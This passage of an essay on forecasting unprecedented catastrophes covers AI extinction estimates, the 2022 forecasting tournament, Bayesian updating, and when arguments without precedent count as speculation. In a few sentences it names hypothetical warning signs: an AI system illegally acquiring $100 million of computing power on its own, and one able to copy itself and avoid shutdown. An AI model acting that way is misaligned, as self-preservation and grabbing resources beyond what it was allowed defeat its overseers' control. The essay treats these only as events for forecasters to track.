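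It is harder to tell whether skill at such questions would carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. His record on elections is no reason to believe his prediction about aliens.

They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI is very powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They think the logarithmic score also pushes the figures up, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster will lean towards the top of her range.

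The suspicion about who becomes a forecaster is reasonable, though nobody has measured the effect. The point about scoring is weaker. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, she scores best by reporting the average, about 0.5%. That is close to the top of her range, but it is the right probability, because about 101 in 20,000 such cases would end in disaster.

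### What a guess is good for

Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor give this as an example of how differently people read the same number. It is also an argument for using numbers, because if she had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have known she thought catastrophe was that likely.

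Using numbers also lets two people see what they disagree about. Say Ann puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and Ben puts it at 0.1%. Ann thinks an AI-assisted attack is 80% likely to shut down a national power grid within five years, and if it did, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 11%. Ben thinks such an attack is 1% likely and would raise his estimate of catastrophe to 5%. By the averaging rule for evidence, if the five years pass without an attack, Ann has to drop to 6% and Ben to 0.05%. They therefore know in advance that their estimates of catastrophe will end up closer together whether or not the attack happens.

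The rule can also reveal inconsistent estimates. If Ben said that the attack would raise his estimate to 20%, his figures would contradict each other, because a 1% chance of the attack times a 20% chance of catastrophe after it is already 0.2%, twice his total. Checking for consistency doesn't show that either of them started from a sensible number, but we can't do even that much with an estimate given only as "very unlikely".

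A reader who commented on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objected that if the risk is impossible to estimate, nobody can say that it is low. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. That is also a forecast about an event without precedent, and they leave its defence to a later essay. Their criticism of other people's figures is an undercutting reason, meaning that it removes the support for an estimate of 10% without supporting an estimate of 0.01%.

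Another reader pointed out that a bare percentage for AI leaves out what people will do about the danger. An astronomer can estimate how often asteroids would hit the Earth if nobody deflected them. AI has no such baseline, because making a machine do what its users want is also part of making a product that sells. So two forecasters might agree about how dangerous the technology is but give different figures because they expect different precautions.

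Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This applies whether the risk is high or low. If a government wants to stop companies from publishing their AI models for anyone to use, it owes an explanation to those who would lose by this, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't an explanation, even if it's right. They therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, though they accept that a company making its own decisions may find such forecasts helpful.

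This is a good principle about what governments owe people, but it doesn't tell anyone what to believe. A minister who can't justify a ban to the public may still have good reason to be worried, and could look for measures that people would accept without agreeing on the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that would do good across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. The first reader added that such policies should also help if the risk is high.

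### A quiet record that fits both theories

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, raises a more basic objection. It argues that even a forecaster with perfect reasoning and unlimited computing power would give an answer that depended on her starting assumptions.

He calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks would give about the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical even though nobody has seen one, because astronomers keep measuring orbits and have to agree given the measurements. More data usually has this effect. For example, very different initial estimates of the risk of a nuclear attack moved close together after 81 years without one.

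With AI, he says, this doesn't happen. The theory that superintelligent machines will kill everyone and the theory that they will be safe both predict no catastrophe in the years before such machines exist. Each quiet year is about equally probable under both theories, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1 and the prior never changes.

Even a perfect reasoner can't settle the probability by favouring the simpler theory, either. Mathematicians can measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and halve its prior probability for every extra bit. But the length depends on the programming language. Suppose one theory puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% and its rival puts it at 5%. If the first theory is ten bits shorter than its rival in one language and ten bits longer in another, the prior odds are about 1,000 to 1 in its favour in one language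 and 1,000 to 1 against it in the other. The overall estimate is then about 90% or about 5%, depending on the language.

The author's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would not settle the matter is true only for theories that place all the danger after some event that hasn't happened yet, such as the building of the first superintelligent machine. On those theories, we can learn as little about the danger from the safe years so far as we could have learned about meltdowns from the years before the first nuclear reactor. But if a theory gave AI a steady 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the probability of a thousand safe years would be about 1 in 23,000, so living through them would be strong evidence against that theory.

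Even these theories usually predict something else that people can check, such as the smaller accidents that Ord and colleagues recommended looking at. The essay similarly proposes that both sides agree on an event that has to come before the catastrophe. For a new pandemic, this might be sustained spread from person to person. For AI, it might be a system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power on its own.

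A single event of this kind would change someone's confidence in the theory of doom more than any number of quiet years. Suppose the event has an 80% chance of happening by 2035 if the theory of doom is true, and a 10% chance if the theory of safety is true. Someone who gave the theory of doom a 50% probability would raise it to 89% if the event happened (a likelihood ratio of 8) and lower it to 18% if it didn't (a ratio of 0.2 / 0.9).

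The two sides also have to agree beforehand on which side the event would support. When an AI system finds many unknown security flaws in software, one person may conclude that its abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to control it. Another may expect the scare to lead to regulation that makes everyone safer. If they interpret the news differently, more evidence can increase their disagreement.

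Many writers define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The author points out that nobody can confirm a permanent loss by watching for any finite time, because people might recover later. Total control has the same problem if we define it as power that will never end. It is better to ask whether anyone now has the means to remove the ruler, which an observer could at least investigate.

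### Ranges instead of single numbers

If the evidence doesn't determine a single probability, a forecaster can report a range. The essay takes this idea from the econometrician Charles Manski, who calls a quantity partially identified when even unlimited data of the available kind would only narrow it to a range.

Suppose, for example, that a town asks a large sample of its residents whether they support a new road, and 40% say yes, 40% say no and 20% don't reply. Support is 40% if everyone who didn't reply opposes the road, and 60% if they all favour it. Surveying more people doesn't narrow this range if a fifth of them still don't reply. The town can report "40–60%" without assuming anything about the people who didn't reply. To report a single figure, it has to make an assumption about them, for example that they support the road at the same rate as those who replied.

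No ruler in the sample had total control, so the data alone allow any probability from 0 to 100% that such a ruler would be cruel. Assumptions can narrow this range. Suppose 60% of past rulers with great power were cruel. If we assume that security never makes a ruler worse, as Herd would, the range is 0 to 60%. If we assume that more power never makes a ruler better, as cousin_it might, it is 60 to 100%. Both ranges use the same history, so a reader can see that the difference comes from the assumptions, which a single figure like "30%" or "80%" would have hidden.

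A range can also change with evidence. If someone starts with a range of 1–50% and makes an observation with a likelihood ratio of 4, she updates both ends and gets 4–80%. But if she starts with every value between 0 and 100%, her range will stay the same whatever she observes, because some of her priors will be so close to 0 or 100% that the observation barely moves them. To learn anything, she has to rule out some priors at the start, which is also a judgement.

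Beard and colleagues describe a related method, in which a forecaster states only how far each piece of evidence supports each outcome. Someone might decide that humanity's ability to adapt gives a 30% probability of surviving the next thousand years and a 10% probability of not surviving. The other 60% stays unassigned because this evidence gives no reason to assign it to either outcome. On the evidence so far, the probability of survival is between 30% and 90%.

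Honest ranges are sometimes too wide to be useful. One researcher, comparing two estimates for severe magnetic storms from the Sun, said the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". Beard and colleagues also recommend the practice of the UN's climate panel, which reports how likely something is and, separately, how confident its scientists are in that judgement. This would distinguish a 50% chance for a well-tested coin from a 50% chance for a ruler nobody has ever seen.

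One study compared ten methods of estimating the risk of such events for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness, and each method did badly on at least one of the four. The study especially recommended that researchers make more use of structured methods, in which experts explain their estimates, see other people's reasons and then revise.

For example, David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people. They disputed that it could happen. He then asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and what such a disease would have to be like. In the end only one still called it impossible, and his reason was that public health measures would always stop the disease in time. The others had apparently treated the lack of a precedent as a reason to call it impossible.

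### The tournament of 2022

The largest structured attempt to forecast human extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Eighty-nine were experts in these subjects, and 80 were superforecasters, people with unusually good records on questions about the near future. They saw each other's reasons and could earn rewards for persuading others.

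The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates close to zero, and few people in the study changed their minds.

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. This works if effort brings everyone closer to the truth, because the truth is then the best guess at other people's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor object that where there is little evidence, people may score better by copying a well-known earlier estimate. The 2022 medians could become such estimates, and later forecasts might then agree without being more accurate.

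By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but neither group's individual forecasters beat the simple rule of predicting that every trend would continue.

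On AI there was a clear difference. Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
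| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

These four results are far from independent, since faster AI progress in general would raise them all together. If we count them as a single observation, they favour the experts, who expected AI to improve faster, by only about 3 to 1. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios and get about 65 to 1.

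Results on near-term questions are much less informative about extinction. The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and how worried they were about long-term risks. This may be partly because most participants were about equally accurate, and partly because many of the questions concerned things like the price of hydrogen, which have no obvious connection with extinction. Beard and colleagues had noted that superforecasters do much worse on questions more than a year ahead, so even a strong correlation would have been an uncertain guide to 2100.

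### Looking for an event that would settle it

In April and May 2023, the Institute tried something close to the remedy of agreeing on events in advance. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The worried group were all experts on the subject, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

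By the end, the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. One of the best questions they found was whether testers would discover that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

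Evidence short of a catastrophe can in principle decide between the theories, but it can do little to decide between them by 2030. The two sides expect different things in the near future, though their predictions differ too little, or they care too little about the result, for any one answer to bring them to agree.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including great and lasting unhappiness, the worried group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force in the world by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about how fast AI will advance, and new evidence about that arrives every year.

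The rest looks like the reference class problem again. The sceptics started from the world's usually slow pace of change, while the worried group started from the large animals that died out when humans arrived. The worried group also trusted long theoretical arguments more. A commenter suggested that they had little choice, because anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to rely on theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that having to rely on them doesn't make them more reliable.

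Since 2025 the Institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how large an effect they expect AI to have by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between them. The superforecasters now expect AI systems to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect.

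The panel's estimates of danger also depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that, at some time before 2100, an AI catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Specifying the speed of progress partly answers the complaint that a bare percentage has no baseline, because forecasters then know which future to imagine. The figures can't be compared directly with those of 2022, which were about extinction.

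Participants in the same survey also forecast a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio of the two forecasts will be about 0.9, so the disaster will hardly favour either group's forecast.

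## When is an argument without precedents speculation, and when does it inform?

When events won't settle a dispute for decades, people have to judge it by the arguments. An argument about something unprecedented can be informative, though people often dismiss it as speculation. For example, the physicists' case for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider was much more than a guess, even though nobody had run a machine like it before.

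### Assumptions without known evidence

Newton urged scientists never to speculate, while Einstein thought that only daring speculations could advance science. Achinstein's philosophical book *Speculation* starts from this disagreement and first tries to define speculating. He says people speculate when they introduce an assumption to explain or predict something without knowing that there is evidence for the assumption. In the cases that interest him most, they also think the assumption is or might be true.

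Achinstein argues that a fact can raise the probability of a claim without being evidence for it. For example, owning a lottery ticket raises the probability of winning but isn't evidence that the owner will win. He requires a better than even chance that an explanation connects the fact and the claim, as rain explains wet streets. This seems too strict for unprecedented situations, where the best available fact may only raise a claim's probability from 1% to 30%.

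Achinstein rejects Newton's ban on speculation, because Newton broke it himself. He also rejects the view of Karl Popper and others that scientists may speculate as long as they test their speculations, because it gives no guidance on when they must test them. He also disagrees with the view, which he attributes to Paul Feyerabend, that speculation needs no limits. He thinks the right standards depend on the aims and knowledge of the people involved. In a review of *Speculation*, Schindler finds him "disappointingly unclear" about what these standards are.

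Schindler also objects that the definition depends too much on what one person knows. It would count someone who has never heard of the evidence for man-made climate change as speculating about it, when he is just ignorant. Haufe (2019), in another review of *Speculation*, complains that Achinstein counts almost anything as speculation. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell described magnetic fields with the mathematics of a fluid that he said did not exist. Achinstein calls this a special kind of speculation, but Haufe thinks Maxwell was no more speculating than Shakespeare was when he made Hamlet a prince.

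We can avoid the problem of ignorance by asking what anyone knows, instead of what one person knows. An argument is then speculative if no one knows of any evidence for at least one of its premises, however good the rest of the argument is. Its conclusion may still be true. An argument is informative if its premises have support of their own and it would have reached a different conclusion had the facts been different.

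### What a speculation makes possible

Some speculations are useful even without evidence. Currie (2021), in *Science & Speculation*, argues that philosophers should define speculation by its purpose. He calls a hypothesis speculative if it is meant to be productive, for example by suggesting experiments, opening up a new subject, showing that something is possible or connecting things scientists already know.

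Critics of evolution have claimed that some biological structures are too complicated to have evolved step by step. A biologist can answer by describing one series of steps that could have produced such a structure. She doesn't have to show that evolution took that path, because the critics claimed that no path existed. Showing that something is probable requires much more than describing one way it could happen.

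Speculation can also connect separate findings. Suppose a plant-eating animal disappears from the fossil record around the time grassland replaced forest, and a palaeontologist guesses that it couldn't adapt. If its teeth turn out to be suited to leaves and not to grass, the guess becomes more credible because it fits what ecologists know about such changes.

The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin distrusted this kind of reasoning because "plausible stories can always be told." They complained that when evidence refuted one story about why a trait had evolved, biologists usually just told another. Currie and Kim Sterelny replied that a good story is hard to find when it has to fit everything else scientists know.

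Likelihood ratios show how both sides can be right. Suppose a biologist could tell a plausible story for 95% of true explanations and 90% of false ones. If she thinks an explanation has a 50% chance of being true, finding a story for it raises that chance only to 51%. If the story also has to fit the teeth, the climate and the date, she might find one for 60% of true explanations but only 10% of false ones. Finding one would then raise the chance from 50% to 86%.

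Speculation may also just repeat what people already like to imagine. Currie discusses a Smithsonian display in which a *Tyrannosaurus* fights a *Triceratops*. The philosopher Derek Turner objected that we have no evidence such fights happened, and that museums keep showing them because people enjoy them. Anyone who imagines a future world ruler should likewise check how much of the picture comes from novels and films.

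Currie's account is a good guide to which ideas are worth a scientist's time. It is less helpful to someone deciding what to believe, because on his definition even a well-supported hypothesis can be speculative, so a reader can't infer from the label that evidence is missing. He does accept one related complaint, that people sometimes present an idea as well supported when its real value is that it might lead to further research.

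### "If" and "then"

*If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes how people come to treat a mere possibility as a fact they must act on, in debates about technologies that might one day remove the limits of human bodies and minds. It is reasonable to say that if we could ever stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann objects to a shortened version, in which anyone who doubts that research can stop ageing is already complicit in murder.

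Nordmann finds a similar jump in the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell words through concentration. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, at a similar rate of progress patients might communicate at close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. But "a similar rate" could mean very different things. If the speed rose by the same amount each year, it would reach about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or roughly four words. If it multiplied by 20 every four years, it would reach 1.4 million bits a minute, or about 36,000 words.

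He contrasts this with global warming, where people first checked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. He also points out that something can be physically possible, meaning that it breaks no law of nature, even if people cannot build it.

Nordmann's most general charge is that enthusiasts reverse the burden of proof. He quotes Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann reads this as a step from "we can't be sure it won't happen" to even odds, and compares it to creationists' demand for absolute proof of evolution. But Bostrom's advice doesn't need even odds, since a one-in-ten chance would be reason enough to consider the alternative. Nordmann called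 the prospect "incredible", but the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 surveys show that it has since become much more credible.

Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce, and that people shouldn't waste it on remote futures when present technologies need attention. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, science would advance without ethical guidance, and some of the most important work in ethics would become impossible. She thinks people should put their effort wherever it does the most good, which may mean preparing for something very unlikely. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would do $1 billion of damage, and a $100,000 plan would halve the damage. On average the plan prevents $500,000 of damage, so it is worth the cost.

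This is a good answer to the claim that remote possibilities deserve no attention. It doesn't answer Nordmann's complaint about the missing "if", because Roache's calculation needs a probability, and someone who treats a possibility as a fact hasn't estimated one.

An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School proposes that the more someone has to speculate about a technology's features, the more theoretical her inquiry should stay, because imaginary technologies can't support practical recommendations. This is a sensible warning against writing detailed rules for machines that nobody has designed, but it goes too far as a general principle. The physicists who assessed particle colliders had to speculate about strangelets, which nobody had seen, and their practical advice was sound.

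### Five questions to ask

From these accounts we can put together five questions about any argument that has no precedent to rely on:

1. Do its premises have support from outside the scenario?
2. Would it have come out differently if the facts had been different?
3. Could someone tell an equally good story for the opposite conclusion?
4. Does it predict anything in cases we can observe?
5. Does the person making it hold the lack of data against both sides?

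Outside support means evidence that people would accept even if they had never heard of the scenario. For example, astronomers measured the ages of white dwarfs long before anyone used those ages to argue that a collider was safe. Nordmann's counterexample is a newspaper article that predicted routine brain implants within 30 years. The article called this not at all far-fetched because other predictions went further, but a prediction gains no support from wilder ones of the same kind.

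We can test whether an argument depends on the facts by changing a fact and checking whether the conclusion changes. If astronomers had found no old white dwarfs, that part of the case for the collider's safety would have failed. By contrast, suppose an investor says that a company will succeed because it is growing, then says when it shrinks that it will succeed because it is becoming more efficient. He would have predicted success either way, so his prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1.

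One way to check a causal argument is to try to argue for the opposite conclusion. A doctor might reason that a drug that lowers fever will shorten an infection, because the patient will rest better. Another might reason that it will prolong the infection, because fever helps the body kill the virus. Both mechanisms are plausible, so we learn little from either argument until somebody finds a fact that fits only one.

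Popper preferred claims that could fail in many places. A law of gravity for all heavenly bodies is riskier than one for the planets alone, because observations of any star or comet might refute it. The same preference applies to claims about unprecedented situations. If someone claims only that the new situation will be different, nobody can check the claim until the situation arrives. In the grassland example, the palaeontologist could predict that other leaf-eating animals declined at the same time and that grass-eaters did not, and then look for their fossils.

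People often notice a lack of data only when it weakens the other side's argument. Suppose the maker of a new food additive rejects a toxicologist's warning because nobody has tested the additive, and then says it is safe. If the lack of tests weakens the warning, it also weakens the maker's claim of safety.

An argument can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. Even an argument that does well on all of them can be weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, for example.

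### How doubtful steps add up

A long argument can be much less convincing than any of its parts. Suppose it has five steps, and each is 80% likely given that the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

If an argument has five steps, and each is 80% likely to be true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%. The 80% is also a guess if nobody has evidence for the steps, and the result depends heavily on it. At 90% per step the chance is 59%, and at 60% it is 8%.

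It is easy to forget that the probability of each step should assume the earlier steps are true. Suppose a new bridge has a 50% chance of getting funds. Builders who have the money will almost certainly start work, so the probability for that step should be about 95%, and the chance of both is close to 48%. Someone who forgets the condition and puts the chance of starting work at 50% would get 25%.

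A sceptic can also make any conclusion look improbable by splitting the argument for it into more steps. If an argument has five steps and each is given 80%, the conclusion comes to 33%. If the sceptic splits one step in two and gives each half 80%, the result falls to 26%, although he has learned nothing. He should have given each half about 89%, so that together they still came to 80%.

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps can also understate how likely its conclusion is, because there may be other ways to reach it. Suppose three arguments lead to the same conclusion, and each has five steps that are each 80% likely to hold if the earlier ones do. Each argument then has a 33% chance of being right throughout. If the arguments are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.67³, or about 30%, so the conclusion has at least a 70% chance of being true. If they share their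 first four steps and differ only in the last, that minimum falls to about 41%. Before estimating the conclusion's probability, we therefore have to look for other arguments that support it and check which steps they share.

### A settlement on Mars

Suppose two people disagree about whether the first permanent settlement on Mars will still need regular supplies from Earth fifty years after its founding.

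The sceptic thinks a town of a few thousand people on Mars would need supplies from Earth. She argues that even large, rich countries import many of their medicines, machines and computer chips. Antarctica is less harsh than Mars, and people have lived at research stations there for decades, but ships and planes still bring in their food and fuel.

The enthusiast thinks it won't. He argues that settlers whose lives depend on it will find a way, as pioneers always have, and that by then machines will be able to make anything out of local rock.

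| Question | The sceptic's argument | The enthusiast's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Outside support | Good: trade figures and Antarctic supply records | Poor: nobody has built such a machine |
| Dependence on the facts | Good: self-sufficient stations would have ruined it | Poor: he can blame any failed colony on lack of effort |
| A story for the opposite conclusion | A fairly good one exists: stations import food because it is cheaper than growing it | A good one exists: desperate settlers die before they invent anything |
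| Predictions we can check | Small, remote towns import complex goods | None, until he describes the machine |
| Lack of data | She admits that Antarctica is only a rough guide | He says Antarctica isn't Mars, but his pioneers weren't on Mars either |

The sceptic's argument informs because her evidence should make us think dependence is more likely, though it leaves plenty of room for doubt. Its weakest point is that Antarctic stations have little reason to become self-sufficient, a real difference that might matter a good deal over fifty years.

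The enthusiast's argument is speculative because it needs a machine that nobody has shown to be possible. His appeal to pioneers doesn't solve this problem, since the Norse settlers in Greenland had every reason to survive and their colony still died out in the fifteenth century. His idea could still be productive in Currie's sense. An engineer could seal a small town in a desert, give it the best machines available and record what it still had to import. If the imports fell towards zero over several years, the enthusiast's argument would be informative, and the sceptic would have to lower her estimate.

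### Mistakes that cannot be undone

People sometimes have to act before anyone can run such an experiment, and then they argue about who bears the burden of proof. Whether a mistake could be reversed makes a large difference.

Suppose a town wants to release a foreign fish into its lake to eat the weeds. Clearing the weeds is worth $10 million, but there is a 5% chance the fish will wipe out the native species, a loss the town values at $300 million. Releasing the fish now has an expected value of 10 − (0.05 × 300), or −$5 million. For $1 million, biologists could first test the fish in a closed pond and find out for certain whether it is harmful. The town would then release it only if it was safe, for an expected value of (0.95 × 10) − 1, or $8.5 million.

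If the town could instead remove the fish and restore the lake for $20 million, releasing the fish at once would be worth 10 − (0.05 × 20), or $9 million, and the trial would waste money. The chance of harm is 5% in both cases, but the town needs better evidence in the first because it couldn't correct its mistake.

It is reasonable to ask for more evidence from anyone who wants to take a step that nobody can reverse. Giving one person total control would be such a step, since nobody else could then take it back. But doing nothing can be irreversible too. If a patient will die within a month without an untested drug, waiting for a trial is as final as a fatal side effect. Neither side can settle that question by demanding that the other prove its case, so the doctor has to compare the probabilities as well as she can.

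The precautionary principle is, roughly, that people should guard against serious harm before anyone has proved it will happen. Some of its defenders apply it only to credible threats, to keep out wild speculation. Roache notes that this version would leave out some risks that count even in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, such as a very unlikely event that would do enormous harm.

How much evidence we ask for should also depend on what someone wants to use the argument for. Thinking about a possibility for an afternoon takes little effort, so Bostrom needed little evidence to recommend it. Someone who accuses doubters of complicity in murder, or wants to spend billions on a technology that may never work, needs much more.

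### A 1% chance of enormous stakes

A small probability can dominate a decision if the stakes are high enough. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell uses this point to defend longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to how our actions affect the very distant future. Much of the dispute over longtermism is about the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon become very low and stay that way.

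Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% this century. If it stays at 20% in every later century, humanity would last another four centuries on average, and removing this century's risk would add one century to that average. If the risk instead falls to 1 in 100,000 per century after this one, humanity would last another 80,000 centuries on average, and removing this century's risk would add 20,000.

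Now suppose we are 99% confident that the risk will stay high. The expected gain from removing this century's risk is

(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × 20,000) ≈ 201 centuries

Nearly all of the expected value comes from the time of perils hypothesis, which we think is almost certainly false. Chappell concludes that to dismiss the stakes, someone would have to show that the hypothesis has a negligible probability, not just that it is probably false. Calculating with only the most probable model would give an answer of one century, which is wrong by a factor of 200.

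The philosopher David Thorstad objects that supporters of longtermism often assume the 1% probability without arguing for it. The hypothesis requires extinction risk to be very high today, to fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and to stay low for perhaps a million years or longer. Thorstad thinks that a combination of such strong claims starts with a very low probability, and that nobody has offered enough evidence to raise it far. If we give the hypothesis a probability of one in a million instead of 1%, the expected gain in the example is 1.02 centuries, and the hypothesis hardly matters.

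Thorstad also points out that anyone can invent hypotheses with huge stakes. The best-known case is Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of an infinite reward is supposed to be reason enough to believe in God. Critics reply that there might equally be a god who punishes believers. Thorstad's own example is a dictator named Carol who will torture every living being for a very long time. If we assign a 1% probability to a long and happy future and 1% to an equally long and equally bad one under Carol, their expected values cancel out. To avoid this, we have to argue that one future is more probable than the other, which requires evidence.

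The 1% argument also becomes weaker when a conclusion relies on it more than once. If a conclusion depends on three independent claims, each with a 1% probability, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

Chappell answers that he used the 1% only to illustrate how to combine models, not to persuade people who think the probability is negligible. He also rejects the idea that a sceptic's low estimate is right by default, because the sceptic has chosen a prior too. He finds futures like Carol's far less credible than a lasting fall in risk. In a discussion of Thorstad's criticism, one commenter supported this view by arguing that people want to survive and will probably keep trying to reduce the risk of disaster, whereas hardly anyone wants to be tied up and tortured. These reasons come from outside the scenario, but they suggest more strongly that people will try than that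 they will succeed for a million years.

Another commenter explained why assigning a 1% probability can be reckless even when it looks cautious. Suppose seven-year-olds are asked whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, the 20th or the 200th power of distance. If 60% choose the 2nd power and 20% choose each of the others, their average answer is about 45, which is absurd. Even if each wrong answer gets a weight of only 3%, the average is still about 8.5. The children don't know about the overwhelming evidence against the larger powers, and even a small weight can ruin the result if it is assigned without considering such evidence.

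Chappell's arithmetic is right, but Thorstad is also right that we can't get the probability of the time of perils hypothesis from it. In the example, the two models contribute equally when that probability is about 1 in 20,000. We can't tell whether the probability is above or below that threshold just from knowing that the hypothesis is unlikely but possible.
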